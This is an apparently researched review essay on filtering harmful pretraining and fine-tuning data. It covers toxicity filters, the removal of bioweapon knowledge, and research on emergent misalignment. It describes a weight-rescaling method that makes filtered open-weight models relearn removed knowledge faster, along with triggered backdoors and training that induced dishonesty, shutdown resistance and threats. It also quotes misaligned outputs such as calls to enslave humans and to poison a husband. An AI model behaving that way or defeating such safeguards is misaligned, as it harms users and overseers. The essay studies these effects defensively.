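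HarmFormer's scores measure how well it reproduces the labels of the judge it was trained on, including the wrong ones. On self-inflicted harm, it scored 0.88, although the judge scored only 0.69 against the experts. The judge's score is itself rough, because the experts found only 12 toxic pages in this area. If HarmFormer catches 81% of what the judge labels toxic, and the judge catches 79% of what people label toxic, HarmFormer might catch only about 64% of what people label toxic, plus any it catches that the judge missed. On a separate set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI, whose labels did not come from the judge, HarmFormer had a recall of 84% and a precision of 64%, compared with 55% and 82% for Perspective API.

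Pages that report hateful statements caused many of the errors. Suppose a politician says that immigrants are ruining a town. A newspaper prints the sentence, names the speaker and describes the reaction. A supporter's blog prints the same sentence under the headline "Finally, someone with courage". To tell the two pages apart, a filter has to work out who said the sentence and whether the page's author agrees with it. Perspective API cannot do this if the quotation and the explanation fall into different 500-character pieces. HarmFormer processes more text at once, up to 1,024 tokens, but the criticism of the politician in a long article might come later than that. If the blog had no headline, only a reader who knew the site could tell that the blogger approved.

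Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were reporting pages. These errors matter because pages that discuss hate or violence are much more common than pages that promote it. When the researchers ran their judge on a million pages from C4, it labelled 2.8% as topical for hate and violence and 0.3% as toxic, a ratio of about nine to one. A filter that wrongly removed one in nine of the topical pages would therefore delete about as many of them as there are toxic pages in the whole dataset.

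Keeping topical pages may also make models more likely to produce toxic text. Mendu and colleagues gave six pretrained models the openings of passages from web pages and let them write the rest. The judge labelled the result toxic 76% of the time when the opening was toxic, and about 12% of the time when it was safe or topical. However, the researchers had cut the passages at the points most likely to draw out harmful text, and they did not test whether the topical pages were responsible by training a model with and without them.

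### From 491 pages to a million

Perspective API's precision would probably be lower on the web than the 80% measured in the test, so more than one in five deletions would be mistakes. Precision depends on how common toxic pages are, and the researchers chose test pages to include many of them. The experts gave 167 toxic labels across the 491 pages, or about one for every three pages. The judge labelled between 2.1% and 4.1% of web pages toxic, depending on the dataset.

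If 3% of a million web pages are toxic, Perspective API, with a recall of 51%, would catch 15,300 of the 30,000 toxic pages and miss 14,700. Its precision on these pages also depends on how often it flags non-toxic ones, which we can estimate from the test set. If we treat each toxic label in the test set as one page, Perspective caught about 85 of 167 toxic pages. Its precision of 80% there means that it also flagged about 21 of the other 324 pages, or 6.6%. At the same rate, it would remove about 64,000 of the 970,000 non-toxic web pages. The same calculation for the judge gives a slightly better result.

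| In a million web pages | Perspective API | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic pages caught | 15,300 | 23,700 |
| Toxic pages left in the data | 14,700 | 6,300 |
| Harmless pages removed | about 64,000 | about 59,000 |
| Precision | 19% | 29% |

These precision figures are probably too low. Many of the harmless pages in the test set were topical, whereas much of the web is made up of pages such as shopping sites, which should cause fewer false alarms. If Perspective mistakenly flags only topical pages, the test set implies that it flags a tenth of them. Assuming 7% of web pages are topical, it would then remove about 7,000 harmless pages, and its precision would be nearly 70%. But if it also flagged just 1% of the remaining 900,000 pages, it would wrongly remove another 9,000. The true precision is probably between 19% and 70%, but 491 test pages are too few to show where.

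Any filter that catches explicit hate more easily than implied hate also increases the implied share of the hate that remains. Suppose half of the 30,000 toxic pages were explicit and half implicit, and Perspective missed 21% of the explicit pages and 75% of the implicit ones, as it did in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues. About 14,400 toxic pages would remain, and around 78% of them would be implicit, up from 50% before filtering. The audit used short texts, so the exact figures may not apply to web pages.

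### When annotators disagree

All of these scores depend on the annotators' labels being correct, but annotators often disagree about implied meaning. When ElSherief and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort tweets into the six kinds of implicit hate, the workers agreed less than 30% of the time. The researchers instead hired three assistants and trained them on seven practice batches. The assistants' agreement reached 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but was 0.55 in a later check. The two experts who labelled web pages for Mendu and colleagues had higher agreement, 0.77 on a similar scale. Each had more than five years' experience assessing such material.

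Some of the disagreement comes from the instructions given to annotators. Yin and Zubiaga compared the guidelines for several hate speech datasets and found that any racist or sexist slur counts as hate in one, while no single word is enough in another. A third covers only hate against women and immigrants. A classifier that followed one set of guidelines perfectly would make many errors if judged by another.

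When few pages are toxic, even a low rate of labelling errors can distort a filter's score. Suppose the annotators of the million pages correctly label all 30,000 toxic ones but also mislabel 1% of the harmless ones, or 9,700 pages, as toxic. A filter that made no errors would keep those 9,700 pages, so its recall would appear to be only 76%.

Label errors explain only a minority of the cases in which the moderation services missed implicit hate. For their overall comparison on ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues used only sentences on which all the annotators had agreed. When two of the researchers reread a sample of the hateful texts that the services had missed, they judged between 7% and 12% to be harmless and were unsure about another 12% to 18%. But a test that leaves out disputed sentences also leaves out many of the hardest ones. It would exclude the memo about the sales team if even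 one annotator read it as ordinary advice about slides.

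## Does filtering pretraining data remove dispositions as well as knowledge?

Researchers who train models on filtered data and then test them have had the most success with a narrow area of science.

### Removing weapons-related biology

Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, so O'Brien and colleagues wanted a safeguard that retraining could not easily undo. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, and attackers can undo most of them with a few hundred steps of further training. If a model never learned the dangerous material in the first place, there should be nothing for retraining to recover.

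The researchers built their word list by having a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on weapons-relevant biology. They then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. On a test set that mixed papers with web pages, the list matched 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it matched were relevant.

The second stage is a small classifier, ModernBERT, trained on about 198,000 documents. Some of these were papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, because weapons-relevant knowledge on the web does not always appear in journal papers. The classifier processes a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, a low threshold that favours recall.

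The "strong" filter uses only the word list and removed 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents. The "weak" filter treats these documents the same way, but in the final phase of training it uses the classifier to restore some documents that the list flagged, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, repeating a little of the remaining data to replace what was removed.

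They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a harder version that presents each option separately and takes the one the model rates most likely to follow the question as its answer.

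| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 25% |
| Weapons-related biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% | – |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and they lost little or no general ability.

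The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the weapons-relevant papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. It quickly stopped working even after retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models. But 10,000 steps is not a lot, and an attacker who can run a hundred could probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main obstacle may be finding good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

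Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was included. An assistant that can search the web could therefore find and use much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking did prevent models from using the abstracts, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with an abstract in the prompt.

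### Filtering toxic text

Filtering for toxicity has had more mixed results. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to compare ways of selecting data. For one set of models, they removed pages from C4 that scored above a threshold on Perspective API. The strictest threshold, 0.3, removed 39% of the data.

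The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. At the strictest threshold, their average score on question-answering tests also fell by 2.7%. Some of that loss may come from having less data. However, when the researchers removed the 8% of pages with the lowest toxicity scores, question answering improved by 1.7%. This kind of filter also produced the best recognition of toxicity on every dataset they tried.

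One of those datasets was ToxiGen, in which nearly all the hate is implicit. Developers build classifier filters by fine-tuning pretrained models, so a classifier built from a heavily filtered model may be worse at spotting implied hate.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic data might even help once a model has been through later training. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained each version twice. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

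| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity with C4 only | Toxicity with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and rate what the models wrote after ToxiGen prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations away from it as the model writes.

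The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the C4 model without treatment but less toxic with each treatment, though only slightly less after supervised fine-tuning. The benefit of steering peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan.

The researchers' explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

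*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. If *E* is 0, a developer can push against the concept without disturbing any other. If it is close to 1, suppressing toxicity also suppresses something else. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the researchers added more examples of it. They did not measure entanglement directly in Olmo-1B, but simple classifiers that read its activations detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately after training with 4chan.

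There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to implied intent. C4 had been cleaned with a word list, so the "clean" model's training data probably still contained plenty of politely worded hate. Perspective API, which scored the outputs, misses most of the implicit hate in ToxiGen, so a model that switched from slurs to insinuation would appear to have improved. Separately, strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

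### Rewriting harmful pages

Developers can also keep the subject of a harmful page but change how the page treats it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model and a small classifier to score each web page from 0 (safe) to 5, and kept the higher score. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 so that the text explained the harm. For example, a bare caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

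They turned the worst pages, which scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. They also rewrote these dialogues as articles about ethics, which they called moral education.

The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this data, then gave them all the same assistant training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. All the main models then refused almost every harmful request. To see whether the refusals would last, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school maths problems and tested them again.

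| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse, while each kind of added text made it better. In a further version, the researchers inserted a warning tag throughout unsafe passages during pretraining. When the model later wrote an answer, the program dropped continuations likely to lead to the tag. This reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

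The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is small and may have come partly from losing varied data as well as examples of harm. But O'Brien and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested two of these models themselves. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the unfiltered one to retrain into answering harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of an assistant complying.

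### Why facts and dispositions might differ

Li et al. and Maini et al. both broadly concluded from their experiments that a model needs some exposure to harmful text to learn to avoid producing it. That conclusion does not explain the biology results, where the models with less exposure were safer.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from few sources, but not dispositions. A model needs no precise facts to be rude or obliging. It learns to answer questions from millions of harmless pages, for example, and can answer a harmful question in the same way. Removing harmful pages leaves that habit in place, and may also remove examples that would help later training teach the model which questions not to answer.

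The results for filtered models fit this hypothesis, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it. The biology models were at least four times the size of the others, and the researchers tested them on different things. The biology word list also caught 98% of its targets, whereas toxicity classifiers miss many of theirs, especially implicit ones. Toxicity might therefore survive filtering because the filters miss so much of it. A fair test would need a toxicity filter with similar recall.

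Filtering does have some effect on dispositions. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, less toxic data produced a less toxic pretrained model, but the models trained on cleaner data were harder to improve afterward.

Filtering does not always remove knowledge either. Chen and colleagues' filter, for example, did not lower their model's score on questions about dangerous weapons. Precise facts may be easier to remove than dispositions, but the filter still has to find nearly all the documents that contain them.

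### Does slow relearning show that knowledge is gone?

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the filtered models' ignorance is lasting, partly because the models relearned the biology slowly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that relearning speed also depends on how the model stores its weights.

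A language model computes how strongly one word should influence another by multiplying internal numbers called queries and keys. Suppose a query is 6 and a key is 2, so their product is 12. If an attacker multiplies all the query weights by 8 and divides all the key weights by 8, the query becomes 48 and the key becomes 0.25. The product is still 12, so the model gives exactly the same answers as before.

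Retraining, however, now works differently. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to how much that weight affects the result. A change in the key now has eight times the effect, so each step also changes the key by eight times as much. As a result, each step's change to the key affects the product 64 times as much as before, while its change to the query affects the product 1/64 as much. The attacker can do this rescaling in one pass through the weights, without any data or training.

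Rosati and colleagues retrained the strongly filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps, three times for each setting:

| Model | Accuracy on retraining material | Accuracy on held-out material |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, queries multiplied by 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, queries divided by 24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model closed the gap on the material used for retraining. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction increased the number of steps it took to reach 60% accuracy from 125 to 225. The filtered model needed 150 steps before rescaling. An unfiltered model can therefore look as resistant to retraining as a filtered one, even though it has kept all its knowledge.

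The paper also constructs a simple model whose internal representation contains no information about the answers an attacker wants, but which learns them in a single training step. This proves the more general point that measuring how much information is left in a model cannot guarantee that relearning will be slow.

In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* an artifact of how the weights were stored. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, and they later limit the conclusion to their own runs and the number of steps they used. The rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered model on held-out material, though its results varied by about five points between runs. An attacker could also look for a scaling that speeds up the unfiltered model, which might reopen the gap.

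The experiment undermines the use of slow relearning as proof that a model lacks knowledge. It doesn't affect the scores from before retraining, because rescaling leaves the model's answers unchanged, and the filtered models were still guessing when the options were hidden. Filtering probably did remove most of the specific facts, but it may not make them hard to relearn.

### Filtering and adding text about AI

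The best evidence that filtering can change a disposition comes from *Alignment Pretraining*. The researchers wrote 4,174 questions that each put an AI system in a difficult situation and offer it two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The researchers call the second kind of choice misaligned.

The researchers trained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, with and without the blocklist for text about AI. They trained other models on text that included invented documents, such as news articles and research papers, in which an AI faces a similar situation and behaves well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers tested each model after pretraining and again after SFT and DPO.

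| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices after pretraining | Misaligned choices after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Unfiltered, plus good AI behaviour | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Text about AI removed, plus good AI behaviour | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad AI behaviour throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad AI behaviour in the last 1% | 73.5% | 47.5% |

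Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices by about 14 percentage points, and most of the difference remained after later training. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis. However, the text that produces this disposition is unusually easy to find, because text about AI has its own vocabulary. The disposition may also depend partly on knowledge, because the model was answering as an AI and could draw on what it had read about how AIs behave.

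The filtered model may simply have had few expectations about AI. In a separate personality test, it scored worse than the unfiltered model on traits such as narcissism, and its scores were closer to random guessing. The researchers attributed this to the model's poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and once they were in the data, filtering made little further difference. Misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. In one experiment, public-domain stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, helped far less. The successful documents may have worked largely because they resembled the test questions.

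Using the added documents throughout pretraining also lowered the model's average score on general tests from 0.49 to 0.45. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned the model on a narrow set of bad examples.

The results for the models trained on bad AI behaviour resemble those of the 4chan experiment. The model that saw bad examples throughout pretraining behaved better after SFT and DPO than the unfiltered one, but the model that saw them only at the end of pretraining behaved worse. The researchers cannot fully explain this, and they trained only one model for each mix of data, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Each test question also offered only two choices, which is very different from observing what an AI agent does during a real task.

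### What developers disclose

Longpre and colleagues listed 17 well-known language models released up to early 2023. All of them used some kind of quality filter on their training data, but only four used a toxicity filter. In their own experiments, quality filtering made models more likely to write toxic text. The reason is unclear, but it may partly be that books scored highly for quality while containing more profanity than any other source.

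By 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. European law now requires summaries, which name types of filter but omit these details.

Reflection AI reports that the finished version of Beam, its first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures cannot show how much of this behaviour comes from the choice of pretraining data, because the company also gave Beam safety training after pretraining.

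To separate the two, a developer would have to train a second model on unfiltered data and give it the same later training. *Alignment Pretraining* could include such comparisons because each of its models cost about $35,000 to train. Beam has more than three times as many parameters active at any one time, and Reflection AI trained it on about 43 times as much text.

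## Can a set of harmless-looking examples teach harmful behaviour?

A developer can check every example in a fine-tuning dataset with an LLM judge, or even by hand. In the best-known experiment on this subject, researchers removed every explicit reference to security or harm that they could find from a small dataset. Models trained on it still praised Nazis and recommended violence.

### Six thousand flawed answers

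In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which *Nature* later published, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asks for ordinary code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the main models were GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming.

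The trained models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) quotes several. When asked for philosophical thoughts, one model wrote that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans. It also suggested poisoning a tiresome husband when asked what to do about him.

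The researchers discovered this by accident while testing how well models can describe themselves. On a scale of 0 to 100, the trained model's ratings were 15 for the security of its own code and 40 for its alignment with human values. It then refused a request for a napalm recipe. Its malicious answers came in response to innocent questions, such as what to do when bored.

A second model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. On a larger set that they had not used while developing the data, the rate was 5.9%. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave such answers, and even 5.9% is surprising after training on nothing but code. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a weaker effect, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked it for code.

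Later models and other subjects produced higher rates. The *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper includes results from a follow-up study by Chua and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned two models on subtly harmful advice:

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers | Qwen3-32B, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Security advice | 51% | 14% |
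| Insecure code | 48% | – |

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes the same effect in GPT-4o after training on incorrect car maintenance advice. When the researchers asked the model for quick ways to make money, its first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

OpenAI also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. The grader rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect information or insecure code. A filter would have found nothing to remove from the questions, because the model wrote the bad answers during training.

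### Data that had already passed a filter

One of *Nature*'s referees suspected that the insecure code might contain words such as "exploit", "kill" and "payload", which could have taught the model to be hostile. If so, a keyword filter might have prevented the whole effect.

Betley and colleagues replied in the *Peer Review File* that they had already cleaned the data. They had removed all comments, the notes programmers write in code to explain it. A comment such as "send a copy to the attacker" would have stated the purpose openly. They had also checked variable names, searched for security-related keywords, and inspected the examples by hand and automatically. The final dataset did not contain "kill" or "exploit", and it contained "payload" five times, in ordinary function calls.

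The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service, which screened customers' training data with safety classifiers. They report that these classifiers did not identify the datasets as malicious.

This cleaning did not make the code safer. A security specialist could still find the flaws, and a filter that checked code for vulnerabilities could presumably catch many of the examples. But the filter's designers would have to know to look for flawed code, and for flawed medical or legal advice too. Making the errors subtler doesn't seem to weaken the effect. When OpenAI's researchers compared datasets of obvious and subtle errors, the subtle ones caused slightly more misalignment.

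### The same code for a security class

Betley and colleagues tested whether the flawed code alone was enough to cause the effect. They made a second version of the dataset in which the assistant's code was the same but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

This comparison is the clearest evidence that implied purpose matters in training data. In the original examples, the assistant gives a trusting user insecure code, whereas in the second version the user asks for it. A filter that scores only the assistant's answers could not distinguish the two datasets. A word list that also covered the user's messages could do worse, removing the second version because users openly mention insecure code and keeping the original because the researchers had removed such words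 from it.

The referees disagreed about how to interpret the result. One thought that fine-tuning in some sense infers the motive that would have led to an answer, then strengthens that motive. Another objected that this treats the model too much like a person. This referee argued that a phrase such as "for a security class" is a strong cue, and that the model may learn to write insecure code when the cue is present without having detected any deception in the original data.

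Betley and colleagues replied that bad advice in other fields has the same effect as insecure code. That shows the effect isn't limited to programming, but it doesn't settle which interpretation of the control is right. Later work gives the sceptical referee some support. Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, has tested prompts that give an innocent explanation for bad behaviour and found that they may hide misalignment without removing it, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with him. The models trained on the security-class version behaved well in ordinary conversation but might behave differently if a prompt resembled their training data.

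### Numbers with bad associations

Betley and colleagues also built a dataset whose answers contain almost no words. The user supplies a few numbers and asks for more, and the assistant continues the list. The continuations often include numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 (the devil), 911 (the September 11 attacks) and 1488 (a neo-Nazi code). When the researchers asked a model trained on these lists how to make money fast, its answer was "Scam, steal, lie, cheat, manipulate."

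The effect was narrower than with code. One of the researchers explained in a talk, also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, that they saw it when the test questions had a format similar to the training data. At a referee's request, they added two controls, described in the *Peer Review File*. They trained models on numbers that GPT-4o had written without special instructions, and on numbers it had written with similar but benign instructions. Neither control produced misalignment, so practice at continuing lists was not the cause.

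A lexical filter could catch these numbers fairly well once someone had thought of them. It would misjudge many individual examples, since 911 is also an emergency telephone number and 666 can be a price, but counting numbers across the whole dataset would quickly reveal how often these ones appear. The controls don't establish whether the associations were the only cause. A model with malicious instructions might also leave traces in its output that are unrelated to the numbers' meaning, as a teacher model can.

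### How much bad data does it take?

The referees also objected that developers would not knowingly fine-tune a product on insecure code, and that a real dataset would probably contain only a small share of bad examples. OpenAI's researchers tested mixtures of good and bad examples. According to the *Peer Review File*, they found that misalignment appeared only when bad examples made up at least 75% of the code data, while 25% was enough in the medical-advice data.

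On these figures, an imperfect filter could be useful. Suppose half the answers in a set of 6,000 medical questions are subtly wrong. If a filter removes just over 2,000 of the 3,000 wrong answers and keeps all the correct ones, the wrong answers fall below 25% of what remains. A recall of about 67% would therefore be enough, which is much lower than the recall that removing scientific facts seems to require.

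Developers may also be able to reverse the misalignment. OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to zero.

These results come from standard test questions, though, and Qureshi lists dilution with good data and corrective fine-tuning among the measures that may only conceal the problem. The researchers had already shown that misalignment can depend on a trigger. When they trained a model to write insecure code only if a particular trigger was present, its other answers were misaligned only then. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, found that adding clean data can also work against the developer, because examples with little effect on their own can matter once it is added.

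### Examples that are harmless one by one

Every insecure answer contains a flaw, so a perfect filter could in principle spot the flaw and remove the answer. Other datasets change a model's behaviour even though no single example in them has anything wrong with it.

Evans and colleagues had found a simple case shortly before the experiment with code. According to Quanta Magazine, they fine-tuned models on choices such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The two options are worth the same on average, so preferring the gamble is a matter of taste. But a model trained on many such choices became more willing to take risks in general and described itself as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the training data contained no words like "risk".

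In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on outdated bird names. Clarke and colleagues describe the data, in which a user asks for the name of a bird and the assistant gives one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk", that are no longer used. After this fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 behaved like someone from the nineteenth century even on subjects unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

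Old-fashioned bird names are harmless, and a nineteenth-century manner may be too, although it could come with nineteenth-century medical advice or views about women. Other datasets in the same study had more obviously unwelcome effects, including a pro-Israel slant.

An LLM judge checking the bird data for harm should correctly pass all 208 answers. Recall cannot be calculated because there are no harmful examples to catch. A filter would have to examine the answers together, detect that they all come from the same period, and predict that training on them would affect how the model talks about other things. According to Qureshi, Evans makes a similar point, arguing that a model can combine individually benign clues with knowledge from pretraining and arrive at a whole character or worldview.

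### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Something similar may have happened to a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that the previous version, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to cheat it. Anthropic later found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out of Opus 4.8.

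The explanation appears in a discussion of Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. Andon Labs, which created the test, found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the worrying conduct that earlier models had shown. But Opus 4.8 was also worse at business, falling for scams more often and negotiating worse deals.

| Final balance | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
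|---|---|---|
| High effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic solved the problem by removing a whole body of training rather than filtering out individual examples. This meant nobody had to identify which examples caused the dishonesty, but it also removed the useful lessons. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without this side effect.

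The published account is too short to confirm the common description of this case as innocent data with a hidden effect. Anthropic does not describe the training material or say how much of the dishonesty came from it. Some exercises may have rewarded bluffing, for example, and a careful reader might then have foreseen the problem. Anthropic also refers to "training environments", which usually means simulated tasks in which a model acts and receives rewards. A text filter would be of limited use there, for the same reason as in OpenAI's experiment with o3-mini.

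### Does training select a character?

The leading explanation for these effects is that a model learns to imitate scientists, swindlers and fictional villains by predicting their text during pretraining. Fine-tuning then strengthens whichever character would plausibly have written the new examples, along with that character's other habits. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes one version of this idea, the persona selection model, in which training shifts a language model towards the sort of assistant that would behave as the examples show.

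A simplified calculation shows how this could work with harmless examples. Suppose a nineteenth-century character is *r* times as likely as a modern one to give each answer in a dataset. If *O*₀ is the odds of the older character before training, the odds after *n* independent examples are

*O*ₙ = *O*₀ × *r*ⁿ.

Suppose the odds start at one to a million and *r* is only 1.1. One answer raises the odds to 1.1 to a million, a change no filter would detect. After 145 answers the odds are about even, and after 208 they are roughly 400 to one in favour of the older character. Fine-tuning does not carry out this calculation explicitly, and real examples are not independent, but the calculation shows how a set of examples can provide strong evidence when each one provides almost none.

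It also fits the security-class control. A malicious programmer is much more likely than a helpful one to add a flaw to code without telling the user. When the user asks for the flaw, both would add it, so *r* is close to 1 and even 6,000 examples hardly change the odds.

OpenAI researchers looked for such a character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features, many of which a person can interpret. They searched for features that became more active after training on incorrect answers than after training on correct ones. One feature that stood out was most active, in ordinary web text, on quotations from morally questionable people, including a Nazi war criminal and a fan fiction villain, so they named it the "misaligned persona" feature.

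They then tested whether the feature affected behaviour. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, though some were incoherent. Weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less common, and almost eliminated them in the model trained on insecure code. It was less effective on a model trained on bad legal information, so other features must contribute. According to the *Peer Review File*, the five most influential features included sarcastic advice, satire and descriptions of "what not to do". The models may therefore have learned to imitate a kind of writing, the joke answer that recommends something terrible, as much as a kind of person.

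Personas also don't easily explain why most of the answers were still normal. Betley and colleagues suggest that several personas may be active at once and that the one that produces the answer is selected at random, but they call this an intuition rather than a rigorous explanation. Evans suspects that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, may come from a motive that is not fully part of the assistant's character.

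Alternatively, fine-tuning may damage the restraints that developers placed on the model rather than add a bad character. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues for this explanation after repeating the experiment on GPT-4o with the original data. It compares safety training to a superego on top of a text predictor, and argues that the insecure code broke the superego. The model would then fall back on its default behaviour, which includes producing the unpleasant things people write online.

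Several results count against a broken superego as the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues compared their models with "jailbroken" ones, which had been trained to stop refusing harmful requests. These had lost an important restraint, yet they gave far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions. A version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training also became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad data, although it had fewer restraints to lose. And if writing insecure code were enough to break the superego, the security-class version should have caused misalignment too, but it didn't.

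That last argument is less decisive than it looks, because the second dataset may have changed the model less. Training changes a model more when the model gave the example a low probability, and insecure code is more probable when a user has just asked for it. Other possible explanations include ordinary learning from patterns in the data and the geometry of a model's internal representations.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

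Testing these explanations requires far more examples than the few dozen that earlier studies produced. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to create 6,575 small datasets, most with about 150 questions and answers. Each dataset makes a model trained on it more likely to show one of eight behaviours. Some of these are dangerous, such as recommending self-harm, threatening the user or resisting shutdown. Others are merely odd, such as acting distressed or speaking as if from the nineteenth century.

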